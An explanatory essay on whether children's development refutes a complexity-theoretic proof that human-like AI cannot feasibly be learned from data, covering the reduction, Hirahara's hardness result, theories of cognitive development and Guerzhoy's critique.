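# Does Human Development Solve the Problem That Learning-Hardness Proofs Formalize?

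## What does the hardness proof say, and why are children raised against it?

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a machine can learn from examples, and how much time and data the learning takes. Many of its best-known results are negative. For some learning tasks, theorists have shown that no method can be fast on every case, provided that certain widely held but unproved assumptions about computation are true. In September 2024, six researchers from cognitive science, computer science and philosophy applied a result of this kind to the human mind. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), argues that nobody can in practice produce human-like cognition by having a machine learn from human behaviour, and supports this with a mathematical proof.

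They dispute the belief, common in the AI industry, that human-level machines are inevitable and near. They accept computationalism, the idea that the mind is a form of computation, but argue that something can be possible in principle and still take more time than anyone will ever have.

An obvious objection to the hardness proof is that children manage the task. A newborn has nothing like an adult's command of language, reasoning or social life, but nearly every child acquires a good part of it within some years. How much this counts against the proof depends on what the proof establishes and on what happens as a child grows up. The first question is mathematical and requires some vocabulary.

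### Some vocabulary

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a sample is one outcome drawn according to those probabilities. In a distribution over everyday encounters, one sample might pair a situation (a neighbour says good morning) with a behaviour (saying good morning back). A learner receives samples and looks for a rule that will also hold in situations it has not met. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of samples, so the learner must favour some of them from the start. Whatever makes it do so, such as a preference for short rules, is its inductive bias.

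Complexity theorists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps takes a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. A problem is intractable if no polynomial-time method solves it. Researchers can rarely prove this, so they use a conditional substitute, NP-hardness. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP. Researchers show that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a procedure that turns instances of one problem into instances of another, so that a method for solving the second can be used to solve the first.

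Hardness here means worst-case hardness. A method counts as solving a problem only if it succeeds on every allowed instance, including the hardest, so an NP-hard problem can have many easy instances.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a human being. Ingenia can sample at will from a distribution D, which pairs the situations people meet with the behaviours they show. Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning. In their formal version Ingenia receives an integer K and sampling access to D, and has to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), the A that comes out must satisfy

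Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation that comes fresh from D.

Situations are strings of n bits, so n measures how much detail a situation can have. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a human being might show in situation s. The authors assume that B_s has the same size for every s. A behaviour picked at random from B is then human with probability |B_s|/|B|, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat random picking. δ(n) is the probability that Ingenia's procedure succeeds, which it may not do because an unlucky batch of samples can mislead any learner.

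Both quantities can be very small, as long as they are non-negligible, which means that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. A method would meet this requirement if it worked once in n² attempts and then yielded a machine that beat chance by 1/n².

K is the memory in which Ingenia can store the program. The programming language has to be rich enough to express feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines, and the authors allow every program in it to run in polynomial time. This separates the difficulty of running a program from the difficulty of finding it. The theorem concerns the difficulty of finding it, so it would still hold even if a human-like mind took little computation to run.

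In a toy instance, a situation consists of three yes-or-no facts about an encounter: whether the other person speaks first, whether the two have met before, and whether it is raining. That gives n = 3 and 2³ = 8 situations. The behaviour is one bit, 1 for speaking and 0 for silence, and people speak exactly when the other person has spoken first. A function from situations to behaviours fixes one bit for each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. B has two members and B_s has one, so chance is 1/2. With ε = 1/8 and all situations equally likely, A has to be right in at least 5 of the 8 situations. Of the 256 functions, 93 meet this threshold, so a function picked at random is good enough more than a third of the time. A learner that has seen the behaviour in any five different situations can memorise it and pass, whatever it does in the other three.

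This comfort disappears as n grows. With 30 facts there are about a billion situations, and the number of possible functions has more than 300 million digits. A learner with 27,000 samples (30³) has seen at most about one situation in 40,000, so memorising is useless if all situations are equally likely. The limit K helps a little in principle, because fewer than 2^(K+1) programs fit within it. For a given margin, a number of samples roughly proportional to K contains enough information to rule out the bad programs. But trying them one by one would take far too long once K reaches a few hundred. The scarce resource in the theorem is therefore time, and the result does not depend on how few examples a child hears.

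### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction, using a second problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is an integer k and sampling access to a distribution over pairs, each made of an n-bit string and a single bit. The distribution is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. In the "perfect" case, some fast program of at most k bits always predicts the single bit correctly from the string. In the "chance" case, no program of at most k bits predicts it correctly with probability above 1/2 plus a negligible amount, namely 1/2^(n^(1−c)) for a constant c between 0 and 1. Deciding which case holds is intractable.

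Suppose we have a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. We can use it to decide any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. We treat the instance's strings as situations and its single bits as behaviours, set K equal to k, and run M on samples from the distribution to get an algorithm A. We then draw fresh samples and count how often A predicts the bit. Since M has to succeed only with probability δ(n), we repeat this many times and keep the best A. If it beats chance by a clear margin, we answer "perfect", and otherwise we answer "chance".

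In the perfect case, a suitable short program exists, so M must eventually return an algorithm that beats chance. In the chance case, no program within the limit beats chance noticeably, so nothing M returns can pass the test.

The repetition takes little computation. Let n be 100 and let δ and ε both be 1/100. About 460 runs of M give a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and about 230,000 fresh samples per candidate are enough to tell 51 per cent accuracy from 50 per cent reliably across all the runs. That comes to roughly a hundred million tests, which a modern computer can run quickly, and the total grows only polynomially with n. So a fast M would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. No such method exists, so no fast M exists either. This is the Ingenia Theorem, which states that AI-by-Learning is intractable.

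The chance half of the argument depends on the size limit. If M could return a program longer than k, that program might predict well even in the chance case, and the test would no longer separate the two cases. The authors also concede that Perfect-vs-Chance is a somewhat unnatural problem with no special connection to human cognition. This is not a flaw in the reduction, because a reduction can use any problem. But all the hardness in the theorem comes from Perfect-vs-Chance, so it matters what the hard instances look like.

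### Where the hardness comes from

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, settling a question that the computer scientist Ker-I Ko raised in 1990. The theorem shows that the problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions, which means that a fast method for it would give fast randomized methods for everything in NP. The Ingenia Theorem therefore assumes that some problems in NP can't be solved by fast algorithms, even ones that may toss coins (NP ⊄ BPP). This assumption implies the conjecture P ≠ NP and is slightly stronger. Almost every specialist believes it, though nobody has proved it, so an objection that rests entirely on its being false is weak.

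The limit on program size matters more. Hirahara starts from a known hard problem: given a formula built from "and" and "or", find the smallest set of variables that makes the formula true when they are set to true. Even a rough approximation is NP-hard. Hirahara then gives each variable a random key of λ bits. Each sample hides a secret bit. A sharing scheme splits the bit into one share per variable, and the sample contains each share in a form that only the matching key unlocks. A program that contains the right keys can unlock enough shares to recover the bit every time, but without those keys the shares look like noise. Random keys cannot be compressed, so a program's length limits how many it can hold. Asking whether a short program exists therefore amounts to asking whether a small set of variables satisfies the formula.

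The problem stays hard even when the learner may use a program moderately longer than the shortest one. In the perfect case a program of size s predicts the bit, while in the chance case every program of size up to s·n^ε fails, even with unlimited running time. Hirahara's ε shrinks slowly as n grows, so n^ε is eventually smaller than any fixed power of n.

The difficulty goes away if the learner has much more room than the limit allows. Hirahara remarks that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook procedure for solving linear equations, easily finds a rule that fits the samples. The rule is linear, meaning that it checks whether an odd number of selected input bits are 1. The toy rule "speak if the other person has spoken first" is of this kind and checks just one bit. A learner who knows that the rule is linear can identify it from three samples (100 gives 1, while 010 and 001 give 0). For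 strings of 1,000 bits, Gaussian elimination needs a little over 1,000 suitable samples and about a billion steps, which take a matter of seconds. It works in both the chance case and the perfect case. Van Rooij and colleagues informally describe the chance case as one in which no program does better than chance, but this is true only of programs within the limit.

The program that Gaussian elimination yields has to record whether each input bit belongs to the selection, so it is about as long as one input, which describes a single situation. In the instances that make the problem hard, Hirahara's limit requires the learner's entire program to be shorter than that. The limit is about θλ bits, where θ is the number of keys the program may hold, while an input uses more than λ bits for each variable in the formula, and there are more than θ variables.

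A five-year-old does not have to fit everything they know about how people behave into fewer bits than it takes to describe one situation, such as a scene at breakfast. Neither does an engineer with a large disk. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia can buy more memory and will then face the problem again with a larger K. That is true, but the situations in the hard instances for that larger K are longer still. The proof therefore establishes nothing about a learner whose memory comfortably exceeds the size of a situation.

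Learning can be hard even without the limit. As Hirahara recounts, Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984, in the paper that founded the field, that learners who may output any fast program still face hard problems if secure cryptography exists. If a good cipher with a hidden key produced the behaviours, a learner that predicted them would have broken the cipher. The authors could probably drop K by basing their theorem on cryptography instead, but they would need a stronger assumption than the one about NP, since there are known obstacles to proving NP-hardness for learners with that much freedom.

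*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) gets round those obstacles by limiting the data. It proves NP-hardness for learners that may output any fast program but receive few samples. In the classes it constructs, a few samples contain enough information, but a fast learner needs far more, though only polynomially more, and succeeds once it has them. The size limit is therefore a weakness of the published theorem that could be repaired by restricting the number of samples instead, so the argument about children can't rest on that limit alone.

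### What Ingenia gets for free, and what the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues want their result to be a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, so they make Ingenia's life easier than any real engineer's. They list five idealizations:

- (a) Ingenia can sample randomly and without bias.
- (b) The data contain no noise, error or contamination.
- (c) Ingenia may use any means or method to produce the machine, including machine learning techniques that nobody has invented yet and methods that are not machine learning at all.
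- (d) The bar is very low: a small chance of producing a machine that matches human behaviour slightly better than chance.
- (e) An algorithm that clears the bar is guaranteed to exist.

The last of these follows from computationalism, given enough memory, since the process that generates human behaviour is then itself an algorithm of the right kind. Children enter the dispute because of (c). The theorem is meant to cover "any" method, including future ones. If it covered only neural networks, or only the techniques of 2024, a child's success would be irrelevant, because a child may well use some other method.

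They conclude from the theorem that nobody can in practice produce human-like cognition by learning from human data (the feasibility claim). They say that any system engineers make in the next few decades will be a "decoy", astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind and wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations. They extend this to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because they consider each of these open-ended. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece will not help, because a fast way of making and combining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that takes up the result for psychologists, claims that the sun will die out before machine learning produces a human-level mind.

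The theorem is much more modest. Under the assumption about NP, every fast method fails on some combination of distribution and size limit. The theorem does not identify those combinations, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that nobody has shown the human distribution to be among them. It also does not give the size at which fast methods start to fail. The paper that presents the theorem grants that Ingenia may succeed when situations are trivially simple, and holds that situations of real-world complexity demand astronomical resources. But "intractable" only means that the running time eventually outgrows every polynomial. A running time of n^(log log n), with logarithms to base 2, does so, yet for n of one million it is only about n^4.3. To show that a method would still be running when the sun dies,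 one needs a value for n and a rate of growth, and the theorem provides neither.

So one can fully accept the Ingenia Theorem and still reject the feasibility claim. Much of the dispute over children is easier to follow once it is clear which of the two each argument is about.

### Human beings as an existence proof

Readers raised the objection in online discussion when news of the paper came out. At their bluntest, they asked why human brains exist if such a mind is intractable to produce. That version misses the point because the theorem is about how hard it is to find the program. The authors never denied that human-like algorithms exist, and idealization (e) guarantees that one does. They also allow that such an algorithm may run fast, so an adult's ability to think doesn't contradict the theorem.

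The objector needs a case in which some process creates a human mind using a realistic amount of time and material. Childhood looks like such a case, and a dependable one. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls success in building a mind inevitable must provide a tractable procedure for doing so. An ordinary upbringing produces a mind nearly every time. The argument can go as follows.

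1. According to the feasibility claim, no process that uses realistic resources can produce human-like cognition from samples of human behaviour.
2. The claim makes no exception for any kind of process, since idealization (c) allows every method.
3. Children begin life without mature human cognition, and nearly all of them acquire it within some years, with a body and brain of limited size.
4. They acquire it from samples of human behaviour, namely what they see and hear the people around them do.
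5. Therefore some process that uses realistic resources does produce human-like cognition from samples of human behaviour, and the feasibility claim is false.

According to the developmental reply, premise 4 is false because children grow their cognition rather than learn it by fitting a function to samples. Their success would therefore not be a counterexample to a theorem about learning from samples. The response, the irrelevance charge, is that whatever exempts children on these grounds also exempts any learner people could build, so the theorem rules out nothing anyone would want to make.

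## What does it mean to say that children grow a mind and do not learn it?

According to the developmental reply, a human mind develops more like adult teeth than like knowledge of the names of the months. Children start to replace their milk teeth at about six. The process needs food, and severe malnutrition can disturb it, but children don't learn to have adult teeth or work out their shape by looking at other people's. They do learn the names of the months from other people, and a child who hears different names will use those instead.

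The idea that children grow a mind includes maturation, in which the brain and body change along a largely inherited course and need experience only as support or as a trigger. It also includes self-organization, in which interactions among parts produce ordered structure that no plan specifies. Either process would give some reason to doubt premise 4 of the argument from childhood, that children acquire human cognition from samples of human behaviour.

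### Where the reply comes from

The reply that children grow a mind and do not learn it is a reconstruction of what a defender of the theorem could say, and it should not be attributed to van Rooij or the co-authors. Neither their main text nor that of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* discusses children. A similar argument appears in mpweiher's Hacker News thread *AGI is far from inevitable*, where one commenter marvelled that gazelles can outrun a cheetah within days of birth, and another answered that evolution had needed some 3.5 billion years to arrive at walking animals. That answer also credits the animal's success to something other than its own learning, but it concerns walking rather than the mind.

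In the theory-building part of their paper, van Rooij and colleagues hold that a theory of a human capacity must describe something that the person, as opposed to the scientist, could compute in a realistic amount of time. If a theory makes a capacity intractable, they advise looking for a small revision that makes it tractable, and they include learning among these capacities. AI-by-Learning is intractable by the Ingenia Theorem, so by their own rule the theory that a child solves it needs revising, and the child must be doing something else.

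This derivation doesn't tell us what else the child is doing. Perhaps children do learn from samples and only ever meet easy cases, which would be a revision that has nothing to do with growth. Anyone who wants to say that children grow their minds has to add some claims about development, and a defender could set them out like this:

1. To solve AI-by-Learning is to take samples of situations and behaviours from a given distribution and find a program that matches the distribution better than chance.
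2. A child has no given distribution to match, because whatever it becomes counts as human (no target).
3. What a child takes in is not a set of situation-behaviour samples (no samples).
4. A child does not search through candidate programs for one that fits (no search).
5. So a child does not solve AI-by-Learning, and its success does not show that AI-by-Learning is tractable.

The claims about target, samples and search are independent. Twins who invent private words get samples from each other but have no existing vocabulary to match. Someone who practises a tennis serve alone has a target but no samples of anyone else's behaviour. A child who picks up the local accent hears thousands of examples but, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't search by trying out one accent after another.

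### No target

Ingenia's distribution exists before the work begins. Van Rooij and colleagues let it come from a single person or from a finite group of people, and in both cases a machine can fail to match it. A child seems unable to fail in this way. An infant from Lagos who grows up in Osaka speaking Japanese has not failed at Yoruba. If a whole generation of children starts to use a word in a new way, its meaning changes and dictionaries record the new one. In the toy problem with three facts about an encounter, 93 of the 256 possible functions were good enough, but all 256 would be if whatever a child does is human by definition.

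But some children do not acquire a language, and a deaf child whom nobody addresses in sign is at grave risk of this. A child is human by birth, whatever it does, but its behaviour is human-like in the theorem's sense only if it falls often enough within B_s, the set of things people might do in situation s. An ordinary adult in Osaka passes this test against the behaviour of other people in Osaka, by a far greater margin than the theorem requires. The test depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't matter whether the child was aiming at anything, just as an oak can resemble other oaks without trying to.

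Guerzhoy objects that the 2024 paper never precisely defines "human-like", which a proof about human behaviour would need to do. The no-target claim also needs a definition, one that shows how a machine could miss the human pattern while a child could not, whatever it did. Saying that the child's behaviour counts as human because its parents are human would not tell us anything about how hard the pattern is to acquire.

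A weaker version is more plausible, in which what a child has to learn adapts partly to the child. Parents simplify their speech, guess what a toddler means, and sometimes adopt the toddler's words. Nothing in Ingenia's problem adapts to Ingenia. How much this adaptation helps a child must depend on the subject. A group of friends can settle on almost any slang, but a child who decides that seven comes after eight will have to accept the usual order.

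### No samples

Unlike Ingenia's samples, a child's are incomplete and contain errors. A child doesn't always know what prompted a behaviour, such as the letter from the bank that made one parent snap at the other over breakfast. The child also has to work out where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins. Van Rooij and colleagues say that engineers often face both problems, and count them among the reasons why the real task is harder than Ingenia's. So if a child's input differs from Ingenia's only in being messier, the child's success is more impressive and the objection to the feasibility claim is stronger.

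The claim can help the defender only if the child gets something better than samples, which are all that Ingenia's formal problem offers. To some extent, the child does. A child pulls the cat's tail and sees what happens, asks what things are called, and says "goed" and hears "went" in return. Being able to ask questions can make a hard learning problem easy. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can quickly identify any finite-state machine if it can test the machine on inputs of its choice and have its guesses checked. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that no fast learner can predict such machines from random examples alone, provided that standard cryptography is secure.

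But a child who asks questions and uses the answers is still learning from what people do. This version of the claim may take the child outside the formal problem, but it does not support the idea that minds grow. For a mind to grow rather than be learned, the child would have to bring so much to its experience that it had little left to learn from other people's behaviour.

### No search

This is the most natural reading of "grow", but on its own it doesn't avoid the hardness proof, because Ingenia may use any method. A process that took in samples and produced a good program would solve the problem whether it tried programs one by one, gradually altered a single program, or matured as a living thing does.

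Van Rooij and colleagues say that we can treat the building of a human-like AI as a search through a space of possibilities "without loss of generality". In this broad sense, a search is any process that could have ended in many ways, few of them acceptable, so growth is a search too. A defender can therefore use the no-search claim to explain how a child succeeds, but also needs a claim about the target or the samples to exempt the child from the theorem.

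### Growth, triggering, construction and self-organization

Psychologists, linguists and philosophers had argued for decades about whether children grow a mind or learn it before anyone proved the Ingenia Theorem. Four of their theories could support the developmental reply, and they differ sharply on how much experience contributes to development.

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that the capacity for language is in effect a mental organ that grows. On this view, acquiring a language is something that happens to a child in suitable surroundings, much as puberty does. The main argument is that children end up knowing more than they could have worked out from what they hear. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A simpler rule, "move the first one", fits most of the short questions a toddler hears. But it would give "is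 the man who tall is happy?", and children don't seem to make that mistake. Chomsky concludes that they never consider rules based on word order alone. Critics reply that children may hear more sentences that reveal the right rule than he allows, or may arrive at it by more general means.

Chomsky's argument has the same form as the developmental reply: nobody could learn this from the available input, children have it, so they did not learn it. But the child in his argument has too little data, whereas Ingenia can draw as many samples as time allows and has too little time.

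The innate endowment still doesn't determine whether a child acquires Japanese or Yoruba. Chomsky proposed in about 1980 that it leaves a limited number of switches open, such as whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Thirty two-way switches allow 2³⁰ grammars, about a billion. If each switch had its own unmistakable trigger sentence, a child could set all thirty from thirty sentences, with hardly any search. But the form of a sentence usually depends on several switches at once. Edward Gibson and Kenneth Wexler proposed in 1994 that a child who can't analyse a sentence flips one switch and keeps the new setting if the analysis then works. This is a search through candidate grammars, driven by samples of speech, and they showed that it can get stuck on a wrong one. So Chomsky's theory supports the no-search claim for what all languages share, but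 much less clearly for what varies between them. It also gives some support to the no-target claim, because Chomsky regards the grammar in a person's head as the real object of study and "Japanese" as a loose label for many similar grammars.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied a similar idea to concepts. When someone learns a concept, in his sense, experience serves as evidence: a child guesses what "dog" applies to, meets more animals, and keeps the guess or drops it. When experience triggers a concept, it merely causes the concept to become available, as the sight of a large moving object causes a newly hatched gosling to start following it. Fodor argued that nearly all simple concepts arrive by triggering. The psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out his argument in a version by another philosopher, Georges Rey:

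1. All learning consists in confirming hypotheses.
2. A learner can form hypotheses about a new concept only by combining, through logic, concepts that it already has.
3. Concepts such as *dog*, for which we have a word without smaller meaningful parts, are not combinations of other concepts.
4. So a child could only confirm a hypothesis about dogs if it already had the concept *dog*, and therefore cannot learn that concept.

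Carey puts the number of such words in the *Oxford English Dictionary* at over 500,000, and calls the conclusion that virtually all of the corresponding concepts are innate "Mad Dog Nativism". Fodor himself saw a difficulty in the fact that people nearly always get the concept *doorknob* from doorknobs. We would expect this if doorknobs provided evidence for the concept. But if they merely trigger it, anything could have been the trigger, and it is odd that the trigger so regularly resembles the concept.

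Fodor's theory supports both the no-samples claim and the no-search claim for simple concepts, but for little else. To behave as people do around dogs, a child also has to know that some dogs bite and that it is polite to ask the owner before patting one. On Fodor's account, children learn such beliefs from evidence in the ordinary way.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children build their minds. They start with a few ways of acting, such as sucking and grasping, and fit new things into them for as long as this works. When it stops working, they change the way of acting. A four-year-old who sees water poured from a wide glass into a narrow one will typically say that there is now more water, because the level is higher. Some years later the same child says that the amount is the same, and may explain that the narrow glass is taller but thinner, or that one could pour the water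 back. The child comes to this view mainly through its own actions and their results, and nobody has to show it how adults behave around water. This gives the no-samples claim some support for number, space and matter, but little for table manners. But Piaget's child also tries things, fails and revises, which looks a good deal like a search.

Fodor thought Piaget's account was impossible. At a debate in 1975, he argued that no child could get from a weaker system of thought to a stronger one by learning, because the child would need the stronger system to formulate what they were supposed to learn.

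The dynamic systems theory of Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, two developmental psychologists, does without both an inherited plan and a builder. An experiment with adult fingers, of a kind that helped to inspire the theory, shows the idea. Hold out both index fingers and wag them in parallel, like windscreen wipers, then speed up. At some point the fingers will switch, without any decision on your part, to moving as mirror images. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with a single quantity φ, the lag between the two fingers, which is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement. It drifts downhill on the curve

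V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ.

The curvature at φ = π is 4b − a, so parallel movement sits in a valley only while b is greater than a/4. Speeding up lowers b relative to a. Once b drops below a/4, the valley becomes a hilltop and the fingers shift to φ = 0, which requires no instruction to switch in either the brain or the fingers.

Thelen and Smith hold that walking, reaching and thinking develop in this way. Muscle, fat, nerves, the floor and a parent's hands all contribute, and a new pattern appears when one of them has changed enough. Thelen argued, for example, that newborns' stepping movements disappear because their legs grow heavy, not because the brain is following a schedule. This theory best fits the no-target claim, since nothing in or around the child contains a description of the end state. However, the image of a system rolling downhill also fairly describes how engineers train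 a neural network, changing its numbers step by step to lower its error. The two cases differ in what shapes the hills, which for a child presumably includes other people's speech and conduct.

| Theory | What experience contributes | Claim it supports best | Where it fails the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky: language grows | It settles a limited number of options | No search | Samples of speech settle the options |
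| Fodor: concepts are triggered | It sets off concepts that are already there | No samples, for simple concepts | Beliefs still need evidence |
| Piaget: children construct | It shows the results of the child's own actions | No samples, for number and matter | The child tries, fails and revises |
| Thelen and Smith: patterns self-organize | It takes part at every moment | No target | Human behaviour is among the influences |

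A defender can't simply combine the claims in the third column. Chomsky and Fodor can hold that children need little experience because they assume a rich innate endowment. Thelen and Smith reject any endowment that specifies the outcome, so their theory gives the surroundings a much larger role. A defender who takes the no-search claim from Chomsky and the no-target claim from Thelen and Smith has adopted two theories that contradict each other about the same child, unless each applies to a different part of the mind.

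### Carey's case for learning

Carey accepts much of what the nativists say. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), which the 2014 article defends, Carey argues that infants start with rich concepts such as *object*, *agent*, *goal* and *cause*, and with a sense of roughly how many things a group contains. Carey also agrees with Fodor that most concepts like *dog* are not combinations of simpler ones. But Carey thinks children go on to learn concepts that they could not have expressed before.

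To show this, Carey disputes Fodor's first two premises. Much learning involves no hypotheses. A person can memorise a phone number without testing any hypotheses about it. If a rat feels sick some time after eating a new food, that single experience is enough to make it avoid the food from then on, because it has an evolved mechanism that makes just this change. Carey therefore defines learning more broadly, as a change in what an animal represents in response to input that a scientist can recognise as relevant evidence, though the animal need not weigh that evidence itself.

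By this definition, growing and learning are compatible. The rat learned its aversion through a mechanism that grew. A defender of the theorem can point out that children do not test hypotheses, but this shows only that they don't learn in Fodor's sense. They may well be learning in Carey's sense, and hypothesis testing is not part of the theorem.

Children acquire some concepts easily, the first time they encounter a new thing or word, but others take years, and many people never acquire them despite long schooling. This unevenness is hard to explain if concepts grow the way teeth do. For the difficult cases, Carey proposes a process called Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example is the whole numbers.

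A two-year-old can often recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. The child may hand over one toy when asked for one, but grabs a handful when asked for three. Over the following year or more, the child works out what "one" means, then "two", then "three", helped by an early ability to keep track of up to three or four things at once. Then the child notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one more thing, and can use counting to find out what "seven" means. Before this step, Carey argues, the child could not represent exactly seven. The child had a memorised list of placeholder words and a few separate systems for small or approximate amounts, and these cannot be logically combined to produce the concept *seven*.

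Rey objects that Carey has confused having a concept with using it. Rey calls a concept manifest when a person can use it in thought now, and says that a person possesses a concept if it could become manifest. Bootstrapping may well make the number concepts manifest, and Rey is willing to call this learning. But it does not create anything new, because what a mind can express depends on which concepts it possesses.

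Rey's other objection draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", which means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well. In the same way, the first few number words fit both the rule "one more each time" and the rule "one more each time up to ten, and then two more". A child who settles on the first rule must already favour it, and Rey doubts that Carey can explain this preference without assuming the concept that the child is supposed to acquire.

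Carey answers that possession in Rey's sense is harmless but empty. Even the most extreme opponents of innate ideas would agree that babies have the potential to acquire the concept *quark*, since some of them do. A child has to learn with the representations it can use now, so the serious questions are which of these it starts with and what processes change them. Carey considers Goodman's puzzle to be about what justifies our generalizations, whereas a psychologist wants to know which generalizations children actually make and finds out by studying how they learn.

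Carey is more convincing than Rey about possession, and the Ingenia Theorem helps to show why. Ingenia's programming language can express every program of up to K bits from the start, so in Rey's sense Ingenia possesses all of them, including the human-like one. But making the right one manifest takes too long. Similarly, even if children possess every human concept at birth, that does not explain how they get to the right ones within a few years. Rey's point about induction still stands after Carey's answer. The child favours "one more each time" over its strange rivals, so it has an inductive bias that did not come from the first few number words.

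The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further than Carey. The review *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets* explains that evolutionary psychologists think genes specify our specialised mental mechanisms and cultural learning only initializes them. Heyes thinks cultural learning installs them, through general processes of association. If she is right, even some of children's ways of thinking come from other people.

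The developmental reply faces a difficulty even if we don't go that far. In Carey's example, the list of number words comes from other people, who recite it, point at things and correct mistakes. A child who never encountered such a list would have nothing to bootstrap from. Premise 4 therefore looks close to true, at least for counting.

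## If children do learn from experience, is the theorem refuted?

Suppose premise 4 is true of all human cognition and not just of counting, so that children acquire all of it from what the people around them do. A child is then a learner, meaning a process that starts with an innate endowment, takes in experience and ends up with a program for behaving like a human being. Some psychologists already study children in much this way. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* treats them as learners who work out procedures from data, and points out that in many societies they learn to tie their shoes, take the bus and play football, skills they get from other people and not from their genes.

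Even if children do learn from experience, the Ingenia Theorem is still true, for a reason unrelated to psychology.

### What one success can refute

Children learning from experience doesn't refute the theorem. The theorem is that no method can efficiently learn every problem in a given class, and children only need to learn the problems they actually face.

The theorem has the same form. Let M be any fast method, and let D be any distribution that is efficiently sampleable, meaning that some fast program could generate the samples. The theorem and the child's success then come to this:

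- Theorem: for every M, there is some D, with some size limit K, on which M fails.
- Child: there is some M that succeeds on the human distribution.

Children can learn from experience without refuting the theorem. Refuting it would require showing that a single fast M succeeds on every D, for every K that leaves room for a suitable program. A child faces only one instance, so it doesn't solve AI-by-Learning by the worst-case standard.

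The endowment has to work for more than one distribution, since the same infant could have learned different behaviour by growing up in Osaka or in Lagos. But all of these distributions come from ways that people actually live. No child has been raised among people who answer every greeting in a strong cipher, and we would not expect such a child to learn to join in. If a fast program could simulate a child, the theorem implies that the child would also fail on some combination of distribution and size limit. The fact that children learn from experience is therefore consistent with the theorem.

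Hardness results also concern how the work grows with the size of the problem. Finding the shortest round trip through n towns is NP-hard, and a courier who finds the shortest trip through eight towns has not disproved this. Human situations have some particular level of detail, and success at that level is no evidence about how the work grows as the detail increases.

The theorem also does not imply that a single distribution defeats every method. If a suitable program fits a distribution, a fast method can succeed on it by ignoring the samples and printing that program. By idealization (e), such a program exists for the human distribution, so that distribution on its own cannot be intractable in the theorem's sense. The feasibility claim must instead mean that nobody could in practice obtain a method that works on it.

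A defender might answer that the theorem also covers the work of finding a method, since the engineers, their computers and all their future ideas together make up one large method. The theorem does apply to this large method, so if the method is fast, it must fail on some distribution, but we can't tell from the theorem which one.

### Two distributions with one name

Guerzhoy made this the main point of a criticism that came out in 2024 and then appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

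When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the proof, they feed the method samples from an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, where D can be any efficiently sampleable distribution. A method that copes with human behaviour may fail on those samples. According to Guerzhoy, the appendix deals with this by assuming a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". With that assumption the proof works, but the problem becomes the general one of learning a function that is fast to compute from examples, and theorists have known since Valiant's 1984 paper that some such functions are hard to learn. If D has to be the human distribution, the problem is about human behaviour, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to it.

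Van Rooij and colleagues attach some importance to the condition that D is efficiently sampleable. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows many distributions unlike human behaviour, including one in which people mostly utter ungrammatical strings. Another is one in which their behaviour is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. Real behaviour has a lot of structure, which excludes most distributions. People who play chess, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

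To show that something is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of pictures with labels such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". If we replace "situation" with "picture" and "behaviour" with "label", every step of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no machine can in practice learn to label ImageNet. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network whose first choice among 1,000 labels was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a random guess.

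Guerzhoy's other example is to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. However large the pictures are, a learner only has to compute an average and find the dividing line. Yet the argument would make this task intractable too, because it uses nothing about D except that one can sample from it efficiently. One could object to the network example that the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, while the network's pictures had a fixed size, but that objection doesn't apply here.

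The reductio does not refute the theorem. No fast method can learn to label every possible collection of pictures, including those whose labels come from a cipher. But this gives us no reason to think that ImageNet or human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

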